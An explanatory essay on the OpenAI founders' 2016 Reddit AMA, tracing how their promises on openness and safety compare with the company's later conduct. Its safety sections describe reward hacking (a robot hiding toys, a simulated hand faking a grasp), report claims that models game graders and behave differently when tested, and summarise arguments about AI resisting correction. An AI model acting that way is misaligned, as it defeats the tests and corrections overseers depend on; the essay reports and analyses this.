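# The OpenAI founders' Reddit AMA of January 2016

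## Who answered, who asked, and what record survives

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit research laboratory. On Saturday 9 January 2016, four weeks after the laboratory was announced, seven members of its founding team answered questions on Reddit, a website where users post to forums on particular subjects and vote on each other's posts. The format was an AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", in which guests introduce themselves and type replies to questions from anyone with an account. Votes move popular questions up the page.

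The forum was for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so many of the questions concerned research plans and data. A few were about the laboratory's purpose. Users asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics committee, what it would do if openness and safety conflicted, and how soon a powerful enough computer might produce a machine with general intelligence. The replies matter more now because OpenAI has since taken on investors and become a for-profit company, and in 2026 it went to trial against Elon Musk, one of its two original co-chairs, over whether it had kept to its founding purpose.

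### The announcement

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever introduced OpenAI in a short post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They described a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, they wrote, its researchers could concentrate on doing good. The company would encourage staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

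The co-chairs were Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Both were also donors, along with Brockman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the investor Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Y Combinator's research arm, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian technology firm Infosys. Together they committed $1 billion. That figure made the headlines, but the post added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and Fortune (2015) reported this caveat the same day. The nonprofit ultimately raised far less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

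The nonprofit form reflected a worry about who would end up owning the technology. The announcement said that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Altman had been blunter in a private email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. Some Reddit users shared the concern. One asked whether OpenAI would compile open datasets, arguing that private data gives companies like Google and Facebook an advantage.

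One sentence of OpenAI's announcement has since lost the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The post on OpenAI's own site still bears its original date, but the phrase now ends at "as possible". The text that Reddit's users knew in January 2016 very probably still included "safely", which made safety a limit on how widely OpenAI meant to spread its technology. The user who asked about a tension between openness and safety was therefore asking about a condition the founders had already written down.

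The founders timed the announcement to coincide with NIPS, the main annual conference on machine learning, held that week in Montreal. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported almost 4,000 attendees, nearly double the year before, only 400 accepted papers, and standing room only at several workshops. The excitement was over deep learning, which uses neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units. The computer adjusts the strengths of the connections as it works through training examples. By 2015 these networks were setting records at recognising images and speech and at translating text. A symposium on ethical questions took up fears about where this might lead, from unemployment to human survival. Most of the programme, though, was new mathematics and better algorithms, and the reporter for MIT Technology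 Review thought that even a toddler's intelligence would require much more than deep learning.

### The seven, and how they came together

Futurism, a technology news site that published a selection from the AMA, lists the seven who took part. Brockman was chief technology officer, the job he had held at the payments company Stripe. Sutskever was research director. He had studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and had worked with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky to build the image-recognition program that did much to start the deep learning boom. Google bought the three men's startup and hired them all. Sutskever later told the university's Nina Haikara, for *This U of T alum is leading AI research at $1 billion*, that leaving Google was "an extremely difficult decision" because he was happy there and staying carried no risk.

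The other five were research engineers and scientists, most of them at or near the end of a doctorate. Andrej Karpathy came from Stanford, where he worked on networks that describe images in words. Durk Kingma, from the University of Amsterdam, had co-invented a widely used type of generative model, a system that learns to produce new examples resembling those it has seen. John Schulman, from Berkeley, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Wojciech Zaremba came from New York University and later headed OpenAI's robotics team. Vicki Cheung, the group's engineer, had been an early employee of the language-learning company Duolingo and looked after the computing systems on which the researchers ran their experiments.

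The people answering had a narrow range of expertise by design. One user remarked that deep learning was in fashion, as other methods had been before, and asked whether OpenAI planned to work in other fields and who would lead them. Sutskever replied that deep learning was the most promising area at the time, and that researchers on such a small team needed similar backgrounds. The near-term projects he listed matched the group's expertise: generative models, reinforcement learning, and programs that infer algorithms from data.

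Two of the nine founding members named in the announcement, Trevor Blackwell and Pamela Vagata, did not take part in the AMA, and neither did the co-chairs, Musk and Altman. The people who answered would do the research and, in Brockman's case, build the organisation. But when a research scientist promised what OpenAI would do in ten years, that was a statement of intent by someone who might not get to decide.

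When asked how OpenAI had come about, and whether an investor had approached the team with the idea, Brockman called it a meeting of minds that had started as "a bunch of pairwise conversations about the future of AI" among people from the technology industry and from research. These became a plan for an organisation at a dinner in Palo Alto in the summer of 2015, and he then worked full-time on assembling the group.

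Other accounts fit this reasonably well, though the emphasis differs. Altman's email to Musk in May is evidently one of the paired conversations. In a later post on his own blog, Brockman dates the dinner to August 2015 and names Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself among a handful of guests. He writes that everyone brought ideas of their own, but Musk and Altman "had a crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. The Reddit version omits that the two co-chairs had arrived with the plan. The founders also do not quite agree on where the dinner took place. Sutskever remembered a restaurant on Sand Hill Road in neighbouring Menlo Park, but had forgotten its name. Much was still undecided in the autumn. In emails that OpenAI has since released, Musk told Altman on 20 November, three weeks before the announcement, that the new body should be independent of Y Combinator,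 though with its support.

### The people asking

The founders chose r/MachineLearning, a specialist forum, over Reddit's general forum for celebrity interviews. TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016* describes the forum's readers as ranging from veteran scientists to beginners, but the technical level was high. One of the most popular posts in September 2016 was a list of video courses that users considered suitable for doctoral students but not for newcomers, according to KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September* (2016).

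Leading researchers already appeared there regularly. Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook had taken questions, and FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* shows him telling the forum which of his colleagues' methods he could not stand. Hinton followed in late 2014 and, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), called a standard component of image-recognition networks "a big mistake". Guests on this forum spoke as casually as they might with colleagues, and the OpenAI answers are somewhat casual too.

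The audience also had firm, practical views about openness. When Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a well-known Swiss laboratory, held his AMA in March 2015, the most popular question was why his group did not post the code behind its competition wins. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* records that the user who asked it called the results impressive but almost no help to anyone else's research. Readers like these would judge a laboratory with "Open" in its name by whether they could download its programs. One of them asked where OpenAI's code would be, and Brockman said it would be on GitHub, the usual site for sharing software.

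They were also possible employees. Futurism's selection opens by noting that OpenAI was hiring, and Sutskever, in an email to the other leaders that same month, gave recruitment as a reason for sharing research. Many people on the forum were interested in jobs in the field. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) reports that when Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, held its own AMA there in August 2016, about 40 of the questions, or 5 per cent, were about the education needed for such a career. Brockman's account of his own path would have appealed to these users. He had left Stripe in May 2015 and taught himself from tutorials, blog posts (including Karpathy's) and programming competitions. He found the field surprisingly accessible and urged outsiders to try it. When a user asked how to support OpenAI, Sutskever answered, "Read our papers and build on our work!"

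The founders were addressing people whose good opinion they needed, and a generous policy on sharing required little sacrifice because they had almost nothing to share yet. That doesn't mean their answers were insincere.

### What survives of the answers

The founders' answers quoted here come from Futurism's selection, not from the Reddit thread. The site offered "some of the best questions" and warned that questions and answers "may be edited for length and clarity". It prints twelve questions and fourteen answers. Sutskever gives five of the answers, Brockman four, Zaremba two, and Karpathy and Kingma one each. The remaining answer, which forecasts translation between any languages, calorie-counting cameras and Chopin remixed as dubstep, is unattributed. No answer is attributed to Schulman or Cheung, although both were present. Only two questions are attributed, both to a user called \_AndrewB\_.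 The links are also missing, so Brockman's sentence on where to find OpenAI's code and data breaks off at an open bracket in three places.

The selection is good evidence of what the founders said in the answers it includes. Several run to three or four paragraphs with their qualifications intact, and nothing suggests that an editor changed their meaning. But an editor picking twelve exchanges for general readers will leave out a good deal, so the founders may have discussed other subjects at length. The exact wording also calls for some caution.

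That caution applies to "superintelligence", the usual term for AI far more capable than any human. The word appears in none of the fourteen answers. The announcement didn't use it either, referring instead to "human-level AI", but MIT Technology Review used "super-intelligent AI" in the opening sentence of its article. Three of the answers come close to the subject. In one, Sutskever discusses both the control problem and the possibility of a discovery that would make it easy to build something malicious. In another, Brockman says what OpenAI would give up if it could not reconcile openness and safety. In the third, Karpathy responds to a user who asked whether a computer from the year 2100 would be enough to produce AGI.

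AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The definition has varied, even within OpenAI. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI described the far end of progress as human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". By 2019, Brockman and Sutskever were defining AGI as automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard based on what employers pay for. The control problem is how to make sure that a very capable AI system does what its makers intend. Sutskever explained it through the reward function, the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour, which the system learns to maximise. A programmer can read a simple rule, such as points in a video game, and see what the system is aiming for. Sutskever's example was a robot whose reward function is itself a large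 neural network. Nobody can read such a network in that way, so the robot's makers might struggle to predict what it would try to do.

The word "openness" caused the most trouble later. Researchers on the forum would have taken it to mean publishing papers, releasing code and sharing data, and the founders often used it that way. They also used it more broadly for the aim that everyone should benefit from AI, which a laboratory could pursue without publishing anything.

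## What "open" meant, and the case against it

One user wrote that AI could become very dangerous within ten to thirty years, through misuse or accidents, and that too much openness might turn out to be a mistake. The user asked how well OpenAI's culture would recognise and respond to signs of danger if they appeared, and what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted.

Brockman began his answer, as Futurism prints it, by saying that OpenAI's only "immutable" goal was the mission set out in its announcement, to benefit humanity as a whole. Everything else, including openness, was a tactic. He considered openness the best tactic for the time being, and said it included publishing, open-sourcing code (releasing it for anyone to use and alter), and working with universities and companies to put AI systems to use.

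Even in 2016 he allowed an exception. He wrote that OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it, but only very rarely and only for exceptional benefit outside that company. He promised less about the future, since it was very hard to predict what would benefit everyone most and OpenAI would therefore keep changing its tactics. It would be "open and transparent about any changes in approach", unless that itself seemed unsafe. If openness and safety proved irreconcilable, OpenAI would put safety first.

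This is a reasonable position. A laboratory that promised to always publish everything would have to publish instructions for a weapon if it discovered them, and Brockman avoided this by committing OpenAI to an aim rather than a method. But hardly any conduct could break the promise, since OpenAI would judge which tactic served humanity. Outsiders can check only two parts of it, that proprietary work for a company would be a rare exception and that OpenAI would announce changes of approach. Brockman also didn't answer the half of the question about how OpenAI would notice danger.

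In reply to a question about an ethics committee, Sutskever wrote that the best strategy at the time was to publish papers, release code and perhaps help people deploy the work. But if OpenAI one day made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, he wrote, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. He explained that the "Open" in the name stood for the broader aim that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible.

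Zaremba, who answered the questions about data, wrote that OpenAI would build a dataset if it identified one that would advance research. His example was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that owed much of its value to the benchmark, competition and workshops around it. But he thought data mattered more urgently to a company that needed a strong result than to a researcher looking for a better method. Another user asked how the research would stay open if companies gave OpenAI data that the public couldn't see. Zaremba replied that most of the work would use public datasets. If OpenAI found itself relying on proprietary data, it would try to persuade the owner to release an anonymised version, or else use less of it. This was the most concrete commitment in any of the answers on openness, and it rested on his belief that good research could be done without much private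 data.

### Alexander's objection

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the best-known case against this openness, appeared on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's announcement and three weeks before the AMA. Alexander was responding to a bolder promise than Brockman's. Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence, and that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people does now. He was worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

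Alexander thought this took for granted that somebody would be able to control such an AI. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some developers will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe. Others will want only to finish first. Alexander calls the two types Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral.
2. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any race that starts level.
3. Dr. Good therefore needs a head start, which he might get if the ablest researchers understood the stakes and joined his team.
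4. Publication gives the head start away. Dr. Amoral downloads the design and switches it on while Dr. Good is still testing.
5. There may be a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. In that case there is no long period in which many people own comparable AIs that keep each other in check.
6. An AI's goals may differ from what its makers meant, and a sufficiently capable one may resist correction. Tests on a weak version may not show how a much stronger version would behave.
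7. If the fifth and sixth steps hold, open publication lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace, possibly at the cost of human survival.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, which Alexander supported with an analogy to evolution. He wrote that it took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that the hard design work lies well below human level, and that beyond it a developer might mostly need to add more simulated neurons. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about engineering. Still, Alexander needed to show only a serious chance of a hard takeoff, because he was weighing that risk against benefits he considered small.

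He went through those benefits one by one. On monopoly, he pointed out that competitors had overtaken Microsoft even though it had once seemed unstoppable. On inequality, he argued that software costs almost nothing to copy. Governments could break up or regulate a company that grew too strong. The remaining danger was an AI that could defeat a government before the government could react. He thought only this danger was serious enough to justify radical openness, but it would require something like a hard takeoff, when giving everyone the design would be most dangerous.

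This argument depends on how bad one thinks concentrated power would be. Alexander was willing to dismiss the danger of Google taking over the world because he was comparing it with extinction, but OpenAI's founders took that danger seriously. In a September 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship likely and extinction unlikely could accept most of Alexander's steps and still want to publish.

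Others disputed the fourth step. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, so a careless individual who downloaded the design would lack the machine to run it. Hibbard worried more about large projects conducted in secret. His reply works well against the concern about a lone Dr. Amoral, but does little to address the risk from a rich company or a government. It is also weaker when a finished model is released rather than a research paper, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

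*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later post, added that a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind to hurry, and that published results would attract more competitors, who might care less about safety. But it accepted that research nowhere near superintelligence is better shared than kept private. Critics and founders therefore agreed about weak AI, but disagreed over whether a laboratory that published freely could recognise when to stop, and whether by then it would have given too much away. Alexander closed by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, but Brockman's answer on Reddit doesn't describe one.

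### The emails of 2 January 2016

The founders had discussed Alexander's post a week before the AMA. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents in Musk's lawsuit. On 2 January Hassabis wrote to Musk about interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that this was no "panacea" for safety, and wrote that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments.

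OpenAI was competing with Hassabis for recruits and planned to give away the kind of research his company paid for. That is a reason to be wary of his motives, but someone else made the argument he linked to, and his motives don't affect whether it is sound.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with overwhelming amounts of hardware. He didn't dispute it, but wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Five minutes later Musk answered "Yup", copying in Altman and Brockman. Both men who explained openness on Reddit the following Saturday had taken part in this exchange or received it.

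| | Sutskever's email, 2 January | Brockman and Sutskever on Reddit, 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "open" | Everyone should benefit from AI after it is built | Everyone should benefit from AI as much as possible |
| Policy for now | Sharing everything is "definitely the right strategy" | Being "quite open" has the best impact |
| Reason for that policy | Recruitment | Benefit to humanity |
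| Later policy | Less openness will make sense as AI gets closer | Hard to predict; tactics will change |
| Keeping the science private | "Totally OK" | Possible if a result makes malicious use easy, or if safety requires it |
| Telling the public | Not mentioned | OpenAI will announce changes, unless that is unsafe |

Nothing in the AMA contradicts the email. On a charitable reading, the founders made a conditional promise and stated the condition openly, to the audience most likely to dislike it. Other correspondence supports this and shows that they didn't invent the condition years later as an excuse. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval for a statement to Wired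 that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term.

The less charitable reading is that the founders chose which parts to tell. Leaving out recruitment was more embarrassing, particularly on a forum full of potential recruits, because Musk had told Altman three days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. But leaving out the forecast matters more. The research director privately expected OpenAI to become less open as it made progress, while he and Brockman publicly said this might happen if a particular danger arose. They were candid about that condition but much less so about how likely they thought it was to apply, and a young researcher choosing OpenAI over Google for its openness would have wanted to know.

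OpenAI published the email on 5 March 2024, after Musk had sued, in a post that lists four of the seven people from the AMA among its authors. OpenAI offered the exchange as proof that Musk had understood the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the clause about recruitment, but this concealed little, because Willison (2024) posted the passage with that clause the next day. The email is strong evidence about Musk, but it cannot show what the public or other donors understood, since they hadn't seen it.

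### The record

On an early mission page, written when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI set itself a stricter test than Brockman's answer, which had allowed secrecy for any reason that served the mission. OpenAI wrote that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies when there were safety concerns. The mission page is more useful for judging what OpenAI went on to do because it distinguishes between good and bad reasons for secrecy.

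OpenAI signed its certificate of incorporation, the founding document of a Delaware corporation, on 8 December 2015, and later attached it to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities. Under the certificate's third article, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" made the legal commitment loose from the start. On the 2017 form, OpenAI added that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way.

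The first major test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full version because it feared malicious uses, such as fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in stages. In November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The episode closely matches Sutskever's caveat on Reddit, since OpenAI gave safety as its reason for withholding the model and explained the decision publicly.

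The change to the certificate followed in 2020. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, quotes the new wording from a brief by Delaware's attorney general. OpenAI had promised to seek to open-source its technology, but the new certificate says it "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". The stated purpose became ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is close to how Sutskever had defined "Open" on Reddit. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, gives the filing date as 23 April 2020. That date has much better support than 2022, which KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial mention in a loose paraphrase, possibly as the date of a remark by Altman.

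The petitioners conceded that there are grounds for concern about open-source AI, but argued that OpenAI made this change to maximise profits. According to KTVU, OpenAI's lawyers gave a different reason in court, saying that open-sourcing would have accelerated competitors' progress. Dr. Good would say the same about Dr. Amoral, so this reason need not be purely commercial. A laboratory that considers its rivals careless can honestly describe one decision as both competitive and safe, which makes OpenAI's motives hard to separate from outside. The change was on public record in a filed certificate, but filing a form in Delaware falls well short of the transparency Brockman had promised.

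OpenAI also changed how it described itself to the tax authorities. Fortune (2026) found that the filings for 2016 and 2017 used the same mission statement, which included the sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) omits that sentence but keeps the aim of distributing AI's benefits widely.

The same return describes how OpenAI handled GPT-3, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Selected developers could send requests to it over the internet, and OpenAI reviewed each app before it went live. This gave OpenAI a way to prevent misuse that it would have lost by releasing the model. But in September 2020 OpenAI announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3 for Microsoft, by then a major investor. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open", as Local News Matters reported from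 the trial. Brockman had promised that proprietary work for a company would be a very rare exception, but Microsoft now had special rights to OpenAI's leading product.

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld scientific details about GPT-4 as well as the model itself. Its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much earlier on. OpenAI was open about the change, as Brockman had said it would be. But Sutskever's main reason was not the one he and Brockman had given on Reddit, and although Zaremba had planned to rely mostly on public datasets, OpenAI did not disclose what data it had used.

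Competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness. On 31 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful model for anyone to download, Altman held a Reddit AMA. He wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the company's top priority. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download and run the trained parameters of the two models, but OpenAI kept the training data private. Before the release, it had tried to train the larger model for harmful work in biology and hacking, and judged that even the altered version fell below its danger threshold.

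In late 2026 OpenAI still withholds the weights of its strongest models. At the trial in May, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source its technology as the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether the charter's "when applicable" clause had obliged OpenAI to release anything.

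## Safety, the control problem and how far off AI seemed

\_AndrewB\_ asked whether OpenAI would have a dedicated ethics team or rely on its researchers' judgment. In Futurism's selection, Sutskever replied that OpenAI would build an ethics committee over time, beginning with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman, but he put more weight on the organisation's aims. He also acknowledged that the control problem would be important to solve "at some point on the path to very capable AI", though nobody could yet build the robot he used to illustrate it. He considered his last point the most important: most breakthroughs would come from the wider research community. He hoped its members would discuss possible harms "even if those issues seem decades away".

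Sutskever had identified a real technical problem but offered no plan for solving it. That was easier to defend if there really were decades left to work on it.

### A robot with a learned reward

Sutskever gave a fuller version that month on the podcast Talking Machines. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Sutskever on Talking Machines*, transcribed the remarks on safety. Sutskever began with Google's search of his own photo album, which was nearly always right, but a search for a dog occasionally returned something that was clearly not a dog, and it was hard to understand why. Such mistakes hardly matter in a photo album, but researchers had begun to build networks that act, such as DeepMind's Atari players and Berkeley's robots. People still wrote these systems' goals by hand, but Sutskever expected later robots to learn their goals from demonstrations, YouTube videos or written text.

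An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. A robot has to tidy a room with ten toys on the floor. Its owner values each toy in the cupboard at 10 points and each minute of work at minus 1. The makers train a network on videos of people tidying instead of writing that rule down, and it learns to give 10 points for each toy out of sight and minus 1 for each minute. In every video, the toys that went out of sight went into the cupboard, so the learned score matches the owner's on all the training examples.

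| What the robot does | Minutes | Learned score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts five toys in the cupboard | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Puts all ten in the cupboard | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Pushes all ten under the sofa | 2 | 98 | −2 |

A robot that can only copy the videos will fill the cupboard and earn 70 on both measures. A more capable robot will also consider the sofa. Choosing it gains the robot 28 points on the learned score but loses the owner 72. The network scored every training example correctly, and the problem appeared only when the robot got better at maximising the learned score.

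The makers can't find the words "out of sight" in the network and correct them. They could retrain the robot with videos of toys under sofas marked as bad, but it might then put the toys in the dustbin instead. The problem doesn't depend on the robot being malicious or resisting being switched off, and Sutskever didn't claim either here.

Sutskever admitted on the podcast that he had little to suggest. He said the questions might seem "a bit premature", and it wasn't clear to him how anyone could do theoretical research on them before the systems existed. The interviewer proposed learning the fundamentals now and applying them later. Sutskever called that the ideal case, but thought it might be hard because future systems were so difficult to imagine. The weakness of waiting is that a laboratory with such systems to study will also have reasons to use them.

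In June 2017, seventeen months after the AMA, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, while a program tries things out, a person repeatedly watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns to predict the person's choices, and the program trains to maximise that network's score. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. Much as with the toys under the sofa, a simulated robot that should have grasped an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

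This method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into chatbots. Schulman, one of the seven at the AMA, led the team that created ChatGPT. Sutskever had identified the right mechanism, although it became important first in chatbots and only later, if at all, in robots.

Christiano now thinks the method is nowhere near enough. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at lectures in Toronto in November, he and Hinton described it as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. As models become more capable, they are learning to game the grading, and testing may not catch this. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told the same audience that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator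 appears to want.

In 2016 Sutskever couldn't see how to start on the control problem. Ten years later researchers have plenty of methods. They can close particular loopholes and build better graders, and Christiano, who helped invent the best-known method, expects this to help for the next few generations of models. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

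### Decades, or less

On Talking Machines, Sutskever said that full human-level AI might arrive in "some number of decades". None of the founders gave a date on Reddit, though one user tried to get one with a thought experiment. The user imagined a genie who would upgrade a Titan X, a graphics card popular with researchers, to the level that current trends suggested for 2050, 2100 or 3000. The user asked whether the team could then build AGI in a few weeks and, if so, what was the earliest year that would give them a better than even chance.

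The question separated computing power from everything else. Karpathy replied that progress was limited by compute, data and algorithms. He considered data just as critical as compute, which most people thought of as the main bottleneck. A card from 2100 would make his existing networks train much faster, but he wouldn't really know what to do with it. Even with thousands of robots that had full perception and instant communication, he thought, nobody would know what software to run on them or what objective to give them. He concluded, without naming a year, that "we're quite far", and that the field also lacked tools, infrastructure and people.

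Karpathy was right that data would matter as much as hardware, but wrong about what kind. He wanted data in a very specific processed form, "not just out there on the internet somewhere", but the GPT models got most of their ability from learning to predict the next word in internet text. His view looks better for the later stages of training. Developers now pay people to rate answers and build tasks with checkable results, which is close to the "more elaborate data/benchmarks/environments" he said he was missing. He was also right that important algorithms were missing in January 2016. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

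"Quite far" is too vague to test against what happened, but Sutskever's emails are more specific. In February 2016 Musk wrote to him that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years. Sutskever disagreed in an email that OpenAI has published. He listed several unsolved problems, including unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled), and added that the field was doing "pretty badly" with language. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of key ideas. Computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell, and he thought large clusters of machines were less important than talented people, which is roughly Karpathy's view.

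By July 2017, eighteen months after he had spoken of decades, Sutskever had changed his mind. He still thought key ideas were missing, but wrote that with enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, which put the earliest date for AGI between 2023 and 2025.

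In the same email, Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AIs should consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by the deadline of July 2020. AI has since met the theorem and competition forecasts, but nobody has completely solved robotics. He was about right for 2020 in expecting convincing chatbots, though none that would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

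Sutskever's later, shorter timeline for AGI has held up better than his earlier "some number of decades", which was too long unless he meant a single decade. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought that OpenAI's previous model, its newest one or the next would pass most people's threshold for AGI. Brockman sells these models, and he admitted that the threshold is blurry. But Christiano, who is trying to slow AI development, told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers carried on as they were.

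The founders did better on the near term, where they were describing work they knew well.

| Forecast in January 2016 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sutskever: tangible results in unsupervised learning within a few years, through generative models | Right, and the most important forecast of the day. The G in GPT stands for "generative" |
| Kingma: many advances in generative models, such as fluent computer speech | Right. DeepMind showed much more natural speech that September |
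| Unattributed: speech recognition and translation "between any languages" should be fully solvable | Mostly right for widely used languages, not for many small ones. "Solvable" had no date |
| Unattributed: apps that count calories, track supermarket stock or detect burglars | Such products exist, with uneven accuracy |
| Unattributed: robotics | A single word in a list, too vague to score |
| Unattributed: software that turns Chopin into dubstep | Right. Music generators restyle existing pieces |

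Sutskever's forecast about unsupervised learning deserves most of the credit, because it gave OpenAI a research direction. But it was hard to square with the calm about safety. He expected rapid progress on what he considered one of the main obstacles to human-level AI, and a week before the AMA he hadn't disputed Alexander's argument about a hard takeoff. Yet he still spoke of the danger as a problem for later decades.

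### What "safety first" came to mean

Brockman had said that OpenAI would prioritise safety if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness. Inside a company, conflicts over safety tend to be about who gets the computers or how long to delay a launch, and they rarely look irreconcilable.

The ethics committee appears to have done little to settle such conflicts. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists Musk and Altman as the only two directors when OpenAI started, so the committee that might have checked the board had the same members. Musk left the board in February 2018. In Brockman's account, reported in KTVU's updates from the 2026 trial, Musk told a staff meeting about his departure that he would build AGI at Tesla and would not work on safety, because catching up mattered most. Brockman recalled him saying, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose."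 Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who challenged Musk at the meeting, testified that the plan had seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless". Neither was a neutral witness, since Brockman was a defendant and Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. But if they remembered correctly, half of the seed ethics committee had given up on safety work within about two years. There is no clear public trace of the committee after that, and it may never have met.

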